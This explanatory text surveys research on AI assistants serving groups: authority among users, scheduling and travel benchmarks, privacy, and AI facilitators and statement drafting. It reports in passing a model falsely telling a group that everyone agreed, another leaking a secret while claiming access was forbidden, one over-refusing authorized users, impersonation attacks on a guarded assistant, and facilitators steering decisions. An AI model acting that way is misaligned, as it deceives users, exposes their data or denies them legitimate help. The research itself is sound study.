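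A developer can fix this, because OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users'. For example, the developer of a work assistant could write that Ben decides on security holds and Ana decides on everything else about the schedule. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, and its summary of the changes covers teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits but does not mention group conversations.

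Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* (January 2026 version) names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and end users. When there are several users, an operator can tell Claude how to prioritize them and can give them authority over different things, so that one user decides on a project's design and another on its resources. Anthropic compares this to the way complex human organizations work.

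This suits Ana and Ben better than a single ranking, since neither outranks the other on everything. But it may be harder for models to follow. In one version of the Muses-Bench test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost 7 points lower, which suggests it was partly relying on the job titles.

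OpenAI and Anthropic both let whoever deploys the assistant divide authority among its users. If nobody has done so, OpenAI's rule favours the most recent message, while Anthropic's approach leaves more to Claude's judgement. When six friends plan a dinner in a group chat, no operator knows which of them should decide, and the last one to type has no more right to decide than the others. An assistant would serve them better by asking the group about a disagreement than by following the latest message.

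### Finding out what everyone wants

In the Muses-Bench meeting test, the assistant has to arrange a meeting among people played by a second AI model. Rank matters little in this test. In half of the 216 cases, everyone states their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask. GLM-5.3 arranged a valid meeting 85.2% of the time when availability was given and 75.0% when it had to ask. Success also fell as groups grew towards 20 people.

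Stronger models found a valid time in fewer than four turns, while weaker ones needed more rounds of questions. Llama-3-70B often settled on a time before asking for everyone's availability. It once proposed Wednesday at 10:30, and Rupert, a required participant, answered that he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of system maintenance. The model then announced that everyone agreed on 10:30 and told Rupert that the time worked for him too.

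Keeping track of separate people seems to be most of the difficulty. Yang and colleagues reran the test with the same calendars, but the model talked only to a single organizer who answered for everybody. Success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models they tried. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 63% to 94% when it had all the information from the start. The absolute figures are less reliable, because success fell by up to 28 points when a different model played the participants.

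A holiday involves many more preferences than a meeting, and people often keep some of them to themselves. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2026) tested AI agents on planning 650 trips within China for groups of two to six. Language models played the travellers, each with a hidden list of preferences, about 23 on average, covering, for example, budget, food, hotels and sights. A preference could be something the traveller required, preferred, would rather avoid or refused.

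Each traveller reveals one to three preferences in an opening message. After that, they may not volunteer any more, but they answer when the agent addresses them and object if the discussion goes against something they feel strongly about. The agent also has to infer from the wording how strong a preference is, since "if possible, I'd like to fly" is less firm than "I must fly". DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered 64% of the preferences, and none of the other eight models discovered more than 31%. Real friends would probably speak up more, so these figures measure how well an agent finds out what people want when they volunteer little.

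The benchmark scores the finished plan with points. A traveller gains 2 points for each "must" the plan includes and 1 for each "prefer", and loses 1 for each "avoid" and 2 for each "refuse" that it violates. These add up to the traveller's utility $u_i$. Group utility and group fairness are then

$$GU = \frac{u_1+\dots+u_N-S}{N} \qquad GF = 100\cdot\frac{\min_i u_i}{\max_i u_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of travellers and $S$ is a penalty for splitting up. Each time the party divides into $K$ smaller groups, $S$ grows by $K - 1$, which discourages an agent from avoiding every disagreement by sending people off separately.

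Suppose Mia must see a temple, likes museums and refuses to eat hotpot, while Jon must have hotpot and would rather avoid museums. If they visit the temple and a museum and then eat hotpot together, Mia gets $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$ and Jon gets $2 - 1 = 1$. Group utility is 1 and fairness is 100. If they eat separately, Mia gets 3 and Jon still gets 1. Group utility rises to 1.5 even after the penalty, but fairness falls to 33, although Mia is better off and Jon is no worse off. The fairness score is higher when utilities are more equal, so a planner that maximized only fairness would make Mia eat the hotpot.

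No model had an average fairness score above 55. Fairness fell from about 75 for pairs to about 35 for groups of six. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that coordination gets much harder as groups grow. Some of the fall would happen even if coordination got no harder, because the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest members tends to widen with more people.

Agents could also ask a traveller to give something up. For four of the models, on average, about two thirds of trips involved no successful compromise. When a traveller does agree, the benchmark scores the plan against their revised preferences, which rewards an agent for pressing whoever gives in most easily, as in the flatmates' quarrel over the radio. Cheng and colleagues limit this by letting each traveller agree to at most two compromises.

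No model produced a valid plan more than 12% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro managed 8% and GPT-5.1 only 1%. A valid plan must pass all nine checks, which cover matters such as opening hours, hotel nights and costs. By far the most common mistake was leaving out the transport between two places in the same city. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this about 42,000 times in 1,950 attempts, or more than 20 times per trip. Travellers can usually sort out a missing taxi ride themselves, so the low scores reflect incomplete itineraries more than poor mediation. For a mediator, it is more worrying that the models failed to discover most of what people wanted.

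### Keeping one user's secrets from another

An assistant that gets people to speak openly will learn things that some of them don't want others to hear. In the remaining part of Muses-Bench, the assistant guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. People not on the list try to get it by falsely claiming authorization, saying the matter is urgent or pretending to be someone else. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized people who get nothing confidential. The usefulness score is the share of authorized people who get what they asked for.

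An assistant that refused everybody would score 100 for privacy and 0 for usefulness. GPT-5.6-Sol leaned toward refusing. It scored 99.9 for privacy and 60.4 for usefulness, so it almost never leaked anything but failed about four in ten of the people entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher for usefulness (84.1) but lower for privacy (91.1). GLM-5.3 beat Claude Sonnet 5 on both measures, so a model can protect privacy better without being less useful.

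Privacy usually got worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth, so the share of unauthorized people who got something rose from 0.3% to about 9%. A company that tested only single questions would miss this. Some models also seemed not to detect their own leaks. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one person access to a vault, later gave the same person a secret session ID in response to a made-up story, and kept responding that direct access was forbidden.

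The presence of other people can also make a model better or worse at keeping secrets, so its record in private conversations is a poor guide to how it will behave in a group. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with only one person talking to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less when it was alone with the attacker, but GPT-5.2, which never leaked in the group, leaked in 32% of the one-to-one conversations. All four models gave authorized people more of what they asked for when nobody else was there, and GPT-5.2's usefulness rose from 60% to over 99%.

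Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorization outside the model. If ordinary software removes the salary file before the model answers an engineer, the model can't leak it. This works well for a database, but a mediator often needs both sides' secrets at once. In the used-car sale, the assistant can tell whether a deal is possible only by comparing the seller's minimum with the buyer's maximum. A separate program could compare the two numbers and give the assistant only the result, but most disputes can't be reduced to two numbers.

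### When a secret has no access list

Outside an office, people rarely write down who may know what. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy in which information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Under this theory, whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it was shared.

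Suppose Lena tells the family's voice assistant that she is pregnant and asks it to book a doctor's appointment for Thursday. The assistant can tell the clinic about the pregnancy, since patients expect clinics to know such things. An hour later, her brother asks the same assistant what Lena is doing on Thursday. He may be entitled to see the family calendar, but the news is hers to tell, even though she never said it was a secret. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss Lena's appointment, he may guess that something is going on. It can instead say that she is busy until noon, which is true and gives him what he needs for planning.

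A list of who may open which file can't express all of this. The clinic may use the news to prepare for the appointment, but not to sell Lena baby clothes. Both uses involve the same recipient and the same fact, and differ only in purpose.

The review by Chen and colleagues suggests that current assistants handle these situations unreliably. In some of the tests it describes, shared voice assistants revealed one user's sensitive disclosure when another user asked about it later. In others, models leaked more in group conversations than in comparable private ones. Assistants also withheld information they could properly have shared. Researchers had tried several ways to make models reason about context, but the review found no test of whether these work for spoken secrets that nobody has labelled as such.

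Contextual integrity is also less helpful when people disagree about the norms. In one of the reviewed studies, parents looked through their children's conversations with AI. Parents may see this as ordinary supervision, while a teenager may see it as spying. The theory helps identify what they disagree about, but it doesn't determine whose view the assistant should adopt.

Keeping one principal's confidence can harm another. Imagine that one flatmate tells the assistant he is moving out next month, and the other then asks it to help her renew their joint lease for a year. If the assistant just fills in the form, it helps her make a costly mistake, but telling her why she should wait would break his confidence. It could urge him to tell her, and suggest that she confirm his plans before she signs. Confirming a flatmate's plans is good advice for anyone renewing a joint lease, and an assistant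 that always gave it would reveal nothing by giving it here.

### People who never chose to use the assistant

The weighted sum includes only users, so an assistant that follows it will ignore bystanders unless the limits in $\mathcal{F}$ protect them.

Chen and colleagues found two main ways assistants involve people who don't use them. One is through the user's data. An assistant with access to someone's email, messages and calendar can also read about their friends, relatives and colleagues, and can infer things those people never disclosed by combining scattered details. A cancelled lunch, a question about time off and a hospital's address might together reveal that a colleague is ill. The colleague can't object, because they don't know the assistant has read any of it.

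The other way is through microphones and cameras. AI note-takers record everyone in a meeting, and wearable assistants and headsets pick up whoever is nearby. This can cause problems for users as well as bystanders. In some tests, a voice assistant mistook another speaker for its user, and that person's words changed the user's request.

An assistant's actions can also harm people. In one case, someone impersonated an assistant's owner and got it to broadcast false claims about another person. Even sharing an account can change how people treat each other. Some users in the reviewed studies deleted their history or left out sensitive details because they expected others to look, and private questions about a disagreement were later used against people in that disagreement.

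The 58 studies described 118 distinct risks. The most common kind, with 52, was information crossing from one person's context into another's. These counts show what researchers have studied, not how often these problems occur. Someone had built or tested a response to 32 of the risks. Responses to another 70 had only been proposed, and the remaining 16 had none.

Several of the working protections stop information before it reaches the model. One system filters out every voice except the owner's. Another, for headsets, crops camera images and asks the user to confirm before uploading them. Both reduce what the assistant learns about bystanders, but in the headset system the user gives permission, not the people in the picture. Some proposals would let bystanders see when a device is recording and opt out, though they would have to notice the device first. Filtering by voice also requires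 the assistant to recognize its owner, and honouring every bystander's choice might require identifying the bystanders too.

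## Facilitating a group's discussion

A *facilitator* guides a group's discussion without deciding for it, for example by inviting quiet members to speak or summing up where the group stands. Few meetings have one. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked up 316 American meeting facilitators in an online directory and found that they typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. An AI facilitator would cost far less, and most meetings that used one would otherwise have no facilitator.

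### How an AI facilitator decides when to speak

A chatbot with one user replies whenever that user writes. In a group chat people mostly write to each other, so a facilitator has to decide after each message whether to say anything. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave this decision to one copy of OpenAI's GPT-5, the evaluator, and the writing to another, the generator. Their system works like this:

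1. Every ten seconds, it checks the chat for new messages.
2. If there is one, the evaluator reads the transcript and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help right now. They are a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's-advocate message that makes the case for an option the group is neglecting.
3. If the highest score is above 70, the generator writes that kind of message in under 75 words. Otherwise the system stays silent.
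4. If somebody posts while the system is working, it discards the draft and starts again from the latest transcript.

The evaluator's instructions list what should raise or lower each score. A summary scores higher when people discuss several things at once or ask what they have covered. A nudge scores higher when someone has said nothing for the last eight to ten messages, and a devil's-advocate message scores higher when everyone agrees quickly without looking at alternatives. Each score falls if the facilitator did the same thing within the last five messages. If two people settle on a candidate within a minute while a third says nothing, the evaluator might give the nudge 80 and the devil's-advocate message 75, so the facilitator sends the nudge. If the silent member then agrees, the nudge's score drops and the facilitator sends the devil's-advocate message.

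The researchers used pilot conversations to check that the system didn't constantly interrupt or ignore silent members. They built two versions. One is a shared facilitator that posts to the whole group, much as Claude Tag does in a work channel. The other gives each member a facilitator whose messages only that member sees, as when people bring their own assistants to a meeting. Neither version writes the group's answer, unlike systems that draft a joint statement for people to approve.

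### Facts that are split among the members

The clearest way to test a facilitator is with a decision that has a correct answer. Psychologists have long used the *hidden-profile task*, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Group members share some facts about the options, but each also has facts that others lack, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing the shared facts.

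In the version Córdova and colleagues used, three strangers chose among three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the researchers told everyone that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The table shows how many "exceptional" ratings each member could see.

| Who can see them | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
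| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Member 1 saw three exceptional ratings for A, member 2 saw three for B, and member 3 saw three for C, so each started out favouring a different candidate. Only the full list showed that A was best. The facilitator knew which topics each member had private ratings on, such as teaching or funding, but not the ratings themselves, so it could learn about the candidates only from what people wrote.

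Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose A unanimously. With a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and with private ones the number was again 26 of 46. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose by a factor of

$$\frac{26/20}{15/31} \approx 2.7$$

When the researchers pooled both kinds of facilitation, the 95% confidence interval for this factor ran from about 1.3 to 5.6, so the benefit could be modest or very large.

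Part of the improvement came from members sharing more private information. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for A, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, too close to 1.7 to count as a difference, although their members repeated publicly known ratings only about half as often.

But sharing information can't explain most of the gain. Córdova and colleagues counted the groups in which all three members had, by the end, seen enough to identify A. Without a facilitator, 9 of 15 such groups chose A, compared with 10 of 12 with private facilitators and 13 of 19 with a shared one. Private facilitators therefore added one success among fully informed groups and ten among the rest, while a shared facilitator added four among fully informed groups and seven among the rest.

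Facilitation may have helped member 1, who favoured A from the start, win the others over. It may also have made groups more willing to agree on someone. Facilitated groups wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. The experiment counted a two-to-one vote for A as a failure, so a facilitator could raise the success rate partly by turning split votes into unanimous ones.

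Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than private ones on seven of eight questions, although the two kinds did equally well. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member got different messages. That worry is reasonable for any mediator that talks to people separately, since nobody can check what it tells the others.

### More facts without better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with a less encouraging result. They asked 281 groups of five to choose which of three fictional cities should host an international sporting event. Each group had either no help, a single reminder to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Both the human and AI facilitators were supposed to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and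 cons.

Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, but they did not make better choices.

| Share of groups | No help | Reminder | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
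| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The differences within each of the bottom two rows are small enough to be chance, but the gap between the rows is larger. Only 23% of the AI's groups chose the best city, although a simple count of the pros and cons that members had mentioned would have put it first in 63% of them.

The likely reason is that members judged information from the discussion in light of an opinion they already shared. Taken together, the facts favor the city of Eldoron, which scores 6 to Myloria's 2 when each advantage counts as plus one and each drawback as minus one. But the researchers divided the facts so that every member saw Myloria ahead, with 3 points to Eldoron's 1 or 2. The groups' choices then followed the facts about Myloria much more closely than the facts about Eldoron.

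This also best explains why Córdova and colleagues found a benefit where Alsobay and colleagues did not. In the hiring task, the three members began by disagreeing, and one of them already favoured the right candidate. In the city task, all five began by agreeing on the wrong city, so nobody had much reason to keep looking. The hiring groups also had a rule for identifying the best candidate, so once they had listed the ratings, they only had to count. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if the whole group chose that candidate. The city groups had no such rule and received the same pay whatever they chose.

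The facilitators also differed. The one in the hiring task used a newer model, spoke only when the evaluator identified a need, and could argue against a hasty agreement. The one in the city task spoke on a timer and only collected and organized facts, which was not what its groups had trouble with. Running the newer facilitator on the city task would show how much its design matters.

The human facilitators were ordinary participants with a short set of instructions, so the comparison with the AI may not hold for experienced professionals, who might do better than either. The human facilitators' messages were about 9 words long, compared with 79 for the AI, and a quarter of them addressed a member by name, compared with two thirds of the AI's. Participants thought the AI was better at drawing out information and summarizing it, but also more distracting, and some felt singled out when it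 called on them.

The correct answer is also clearer in one task than in the other. Candidate A is best by a rule that every member knew. Eldoron is best only if each advantage and drawback counts equally, and a group that cared mostly about the weather could reasonably disagree. Many real decisions can be checked against a fact, such as which disease a patient has or whether a product will sell, even if the group learns it only later. There is no such fact when a committee divides a budget or friends plan a Saturday, but researchers can still ask whether members came to agree, whether everyone had a say, how people felt about the discussion, and whether the facilitator changed what the group decided.

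### Dividing money among charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked all of these questions in two studies with 879 people. Groups of three held three five-minute discussions, each about how to divide a budget among three charities from a list of nine. Every member privately entered a split before and after each discussion. The researchers then paid out $7,200 according to the final splits, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

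In one study, 204 people tried facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, which were all given the same simple instructions. In the other, 675 people had one discussion with no facilitator and two with different versions of a Gemini facilitator. One version summarized the discussion, while the other checked for six common problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and stepped in when it detected one.

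Parisi and colleagues measured agreement with a score based on a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$S = 25 + 75\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is 1 when all three members enter the same split and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, so chance agreement scores 25 and perfect agreement scores 100. On average, discussion raised the score by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarizing facilitator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one. Neither facilitator's gain differed significantly from the gain without a facilitator.

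Facilitation had little room to increase agreement. The median score after a discussion with no facilitator was already 100, so at least half of those groups ended in perfect agreement. Members also knew that agreeing would give their group more influence over the money. This limits what we can conclude about harder disputes. However, a quarter of the unfacilitated groups scored below about 72, so there was some disagreement left to reduce. Facilitation apparently did not reduce it, since the lowest-scoring quarter of facilitated groups did no better.

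The facilitators did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received a share 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. Both facilitators had instructions not to introduce their own ideas. The consensus score does not measure this shift because it depends only on how close the members' allocations are to each other. A group of three who all give a charity 40% gets the same score as a group of three who all give it 20%.

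Parisi and colleagues propose that the facilitators did this by repeating people's suggestions. When a facilitator restates an unusual split, the group has a definite number to discuss, and the split may seem more legitimate coming from a neutral party. In one discussion, a participant wanted to give 50% to each of two animal charities and nothing to a charity for orphans, but offered to change. Another had started with 20% for the orphans. The facilitator mentioned the option of giving the orphans nothing in four messages before the last member accepted it. But it also asked whether anyone wanted to keep something for them, and the group might have agreed to give them nothing anyway.

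Facilitators can also distort a proposal while restating it. In another group, GPT-5 mini kept averaging the members' splits and offering the result as a compromise. One member proposed "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity. The facilitator recorded the rainforest's share as 40, so its next compromise gave the rainforest 21% instead of about 14% and reduced the share for aid to Sudan. The discussion ended seconds later, before anyone could correct the error.

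The evidence for the shift is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The p-values for the Global Fund for Women were below 0.001, though the researchers had not planned the charity-by-charity comparison, and with nine charities and two facilitators, about one of the 18 comparisons would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The explanation comes from reading transcripts. It also requires that the unusual proposals for that charity were mostly low, because repeating unusual proposals would otherwise raise its share in some groups and lower it in others, and the average would not fall.

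There was no correct split, so a shift of this kind isn't an error, and a human facilitator would probably influence a group as well. But nobody chose the direction of the shift, and no group could have noticed it from its own discussion. If a city used one AI facilitator for hundreds of neighbourhood budget meetings, a 5-point tendency would push them all in the same direction.

### Feeling included

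Participants clearly preferred discussions with a facilitator, even though facilitation did not increase agreement. People who said the outcome mattered to them were especially unlikely to prefer having no facilitator. Many of those who preferred a facilitator mentioned inclusion when explaining their choice, and one wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". Those who preferred no facilitator mostly said their group already agreed.

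The transcripts show no such improvement. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality by the variance in how many messages the three members sent. The variance was practically the same in all three conditions: 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarizing one and 2.14 with the problem-spotting one. The number of messages from members fell slightly, from 15 to 14 per discussion.

The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too strong, because people's ratings of how far they felt heard did not rise either. After each discussion, those ratings averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with each of the two versions. The feeling of inclusion appeared instead in the reasons people gave for preferring a facilitator. Being heard may also depend on more than the number of messages a person sends. A member who writes twice and sees the facilitator restate their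 view accurately may have good reason to feel included.

Facilitators can make participation more equal in other circumstances. In the city task, the facilitator got more groups to hear something new from every member. Each person held facts that the others lacked, so the facilitator had a clear reason to call on them. In the charity task, everyone had the same information, so a quiet member may have had little to add.

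The AI facilitators often wrote more than the participants. The summarizing version wrote about 186 words per discussion, while its three participants wrote 128 in total. In the comparison of models, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words to the participants' 100, and Gemini wrote 539 to their 116. Participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least, which wrote the fewest words of the models (226).

### Training a facilitator on ratings

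Training a facilitator on participants' preferences in the charity study would have favoured the two wordier models over Haiku, although there was no evidence that those models helped groups reach more agreement.

Participants' ratings would also fail to correct the steering. Each participant sees only a few discussions, and the lower share for the Global Fund for Women is visible only when someone compares many facilitated groups with many unfacilitated ones. A participant can therefore honestly give five out of five to a facilitator that steers every group the same way. The women the charity supports do not rate the facilitator at all. To detect the steering, a developer has to leave some groups without a facilitator and compare their decisions with those of the facilitated groups.

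A facilitator can still learn useful things from ratings. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own rulebook from 432 recorded conversations, in which groups discussed policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity. They used roughly 70% of the conversations for learning and the rest for checking and testing. One model drew lessons from the transcripts, participants' feedback and outcomes, and another turned those lessons into rules about when to speak and what to say. A judge model then compared what a facilitator would do under the new rules and the old ones at the same point in a conversation. The researchers had adjusted the judge to match human annotators, and it reached an agreement of 0.70 with them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

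The researchers then used the finished rulebook with 154 new groups. Compared with earlier groups whose facilitators followed prompts the researchers had written, participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction. The facilitator also took 24.7% fewer turns and wrote 29% fewer words, so learning from people's reactions need not produce a talkative facilitator. But both sets of groups had a facilitator, so the comparison doesn't show whether having one is better than having none. The charity task also counted as a success whenever members agreed unanimously, so a rulebook that steered groups toward one charity could score just as well.

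### Disagreeing with people who have power

The participants in these experiments were strangers with equal standing. In many workplaces, though, the person with a different view depends on the people they disagree with. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) recreated this dependence with 96 people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and acted as a company choosing a new team leader or a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The junior also believed the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

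Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the AI did the same, but the junior could also privately send it objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel. The researchers expected the channel to protect juniors, because seniors would not be able to tell which of the AI's messages came from a person.

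The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Junior's rating | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI only offered counterarguments, juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalized. One junior said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out, because the AI also disagreed. Juniors with access to the private channel wrote somewhat more, but felt less safe and more marginalized than they did without any AI.

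The interviews suggest why. Seniors gave the AI's messages little weight, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring the AI's own counterarguments hurt no one, but when seniors ignored an objection that a junior had sent through the AI, the junior watched it happen and could not defend the idea without revealing whose it was. The channel kept the junior's identity secret, but it also hid that the objection came from a colleague, and the seniors might have taken it seriously if they had known. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

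Only 12 juniors used each version, so the exact differences are uncertain. In a real company, the seniors would probably know about the private channel. They might then pay more attention to the AI's objections, but with only one junior in the room, they could also easily guess who had raised them.

The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Neither option was objectively better, so this doesn't show that the groups chose badly, but it means the juniors' greater satisfaction with counterarguments isn't evidence that they had more influence. A company could add such a facilitator and see morale improve while its decisions stayed the same.

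### Reflecting before the discussion

A facilitator can also work before the group meets. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

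Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to an AI that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and not supply facts. Others answered nearly the same questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

Questions about these policies have no correct answer, so the researchers scored the quality of the reasoning using the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. A message earns credit for things like justifying a position, responding respectfully to counterarguments and looking for common ground. "I'm against it" scores low, while a message that acknowledges the benefits of facial recognition and then explains why targeted searches with a warrant would provide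 the same benefits scores high.

Groups that had reflected with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. The first difference means that about 62% of the AI groups did better than the median video group. The AI improved scores in groups whose members disagreed about the policy at the start, but made no difference in groups where everyone leaned the same way.

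Reflecting alone did not improve the discussions, and it made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did. Li and colleagues connect this to the theory that human reasoning developed for arguing with others. According to that theory, a person thinking alone mostly collects reasons for what they already believe, because nobody is there to object. The AI based its next question on what the person had just written, which may have been enough to interrupt this one-sided reasoning. However, the increase in extremity was small and, with this many comparisons, could be due to chance.

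An AI that talks to each voter privately before a debate could also steer them, even if it only asks questions. Li and colleagues checked for this by asking for people's positions at the start, after the preparation and after the discussion. About 30% of those who talked to the AI changed their answer during the preparation, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end, however, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction on average. The AI seems to have brought forward changes of mind that the discussion would have produced anyway. The same kind of comparison did reveal a shift in the charity study.

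The quality scores are harder to interpret because Google's Gemma 4, the language model that guided the reflection, also assigned the scores. Participants may have picked up habits of phrasing from the model that it then scored highly. A second model and a human check of 108 messages supported its scoring, so the messages probably contained more reasons and more replies to objections. The index does not measure whether such discussions lead to better policies.

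## Drafting statements a divided group can accept

Some AI systems draft an answer for a group's members to accept, criticise or reject, whereas a facilitator leaves the group to write its own. Drafting can help tenants who want to send their landlord a single letter, or a council that asks thousands of residents for their views and has no time to read every reply.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

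Google DeepMind researchers built one of the best-known systems of this kind, the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. Group members don't talk to one another. The system is designed to work like a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing something to everyone.

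Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing their street to cars, with three in favour and two against. The process takes them about 15 minutes:

1. Each neighbour spends five minutes writing a private opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model reads the five opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each neighbour would rank the drafts, based on what that neighbour wrote.
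4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning drafts.
5. The neighbours rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each neighbour privately criticises the selected statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the neighbours rank those too.
7. The neighbours choose between the best statement from each round.

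The voting rule is the Schulze method. A draft wins if it beats every other draft in head-to-head majority votes. If the majorities form a cycle, the method favours the stronger majorities. Near-copies of a draft do not split the vote, though they can change the result of a Borda count.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by the system's developers, describes the prediction and voting steps as a simulated election. By removing parts of the system, the researchers found that this election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements.

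In a precursor, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues chose among drafts with a social welfare function instead of a vote. They found no reliable difference between the functions they compared in how much people agreed with the chosen statements. When they secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statements depended on what individuals had written.

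### Tests on people in the UK

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Professional mediators might do better. The AI had a larger advantage in speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

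The round of criticism improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the original about two thirds of the time. They might have preferred the revision only because they had put work into it, so the researchers tested another 50 groups, in which some of the revised drafts came from a version of the system that was not given the criticisms. People ranked those drafts lower than the ones that used their criticisms.

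The researchers also asked people before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a simple position, such as lowering the voting age to 16. They measured a group's agreement by the gap between the two sides:

$$\text{agreement} = |\%\text{ who agree} - \%\text{ who disagree}|$$

A group of five split four to one scores $80 - 20 = 60$, and each person who switches to the majority adds 40 points. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

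In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. Exposure to other views therefore can't explain the effect. But agreement also seemed to rise in discussions where the human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, so the benefit may come from having a good common statement, whoever writes it.

Finally, the researchers held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Participants met in groups for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. The assembly did not include expert testimony, which real assemblies usually do. On five of the questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups.

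| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the shifts on prisons and asylum. Views on Brexit did not move.

Good arguments could produce such shifts, but so could a mediator that steers every group the same way, as the facilitators in the charity experiments may have done. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved further towards a position when the AI's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was in the direction steering would produce and was too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Every group in the assembly used the AI, so there were no unmediated discussions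 of the same questions for comparison.

### How much weight the minority gets

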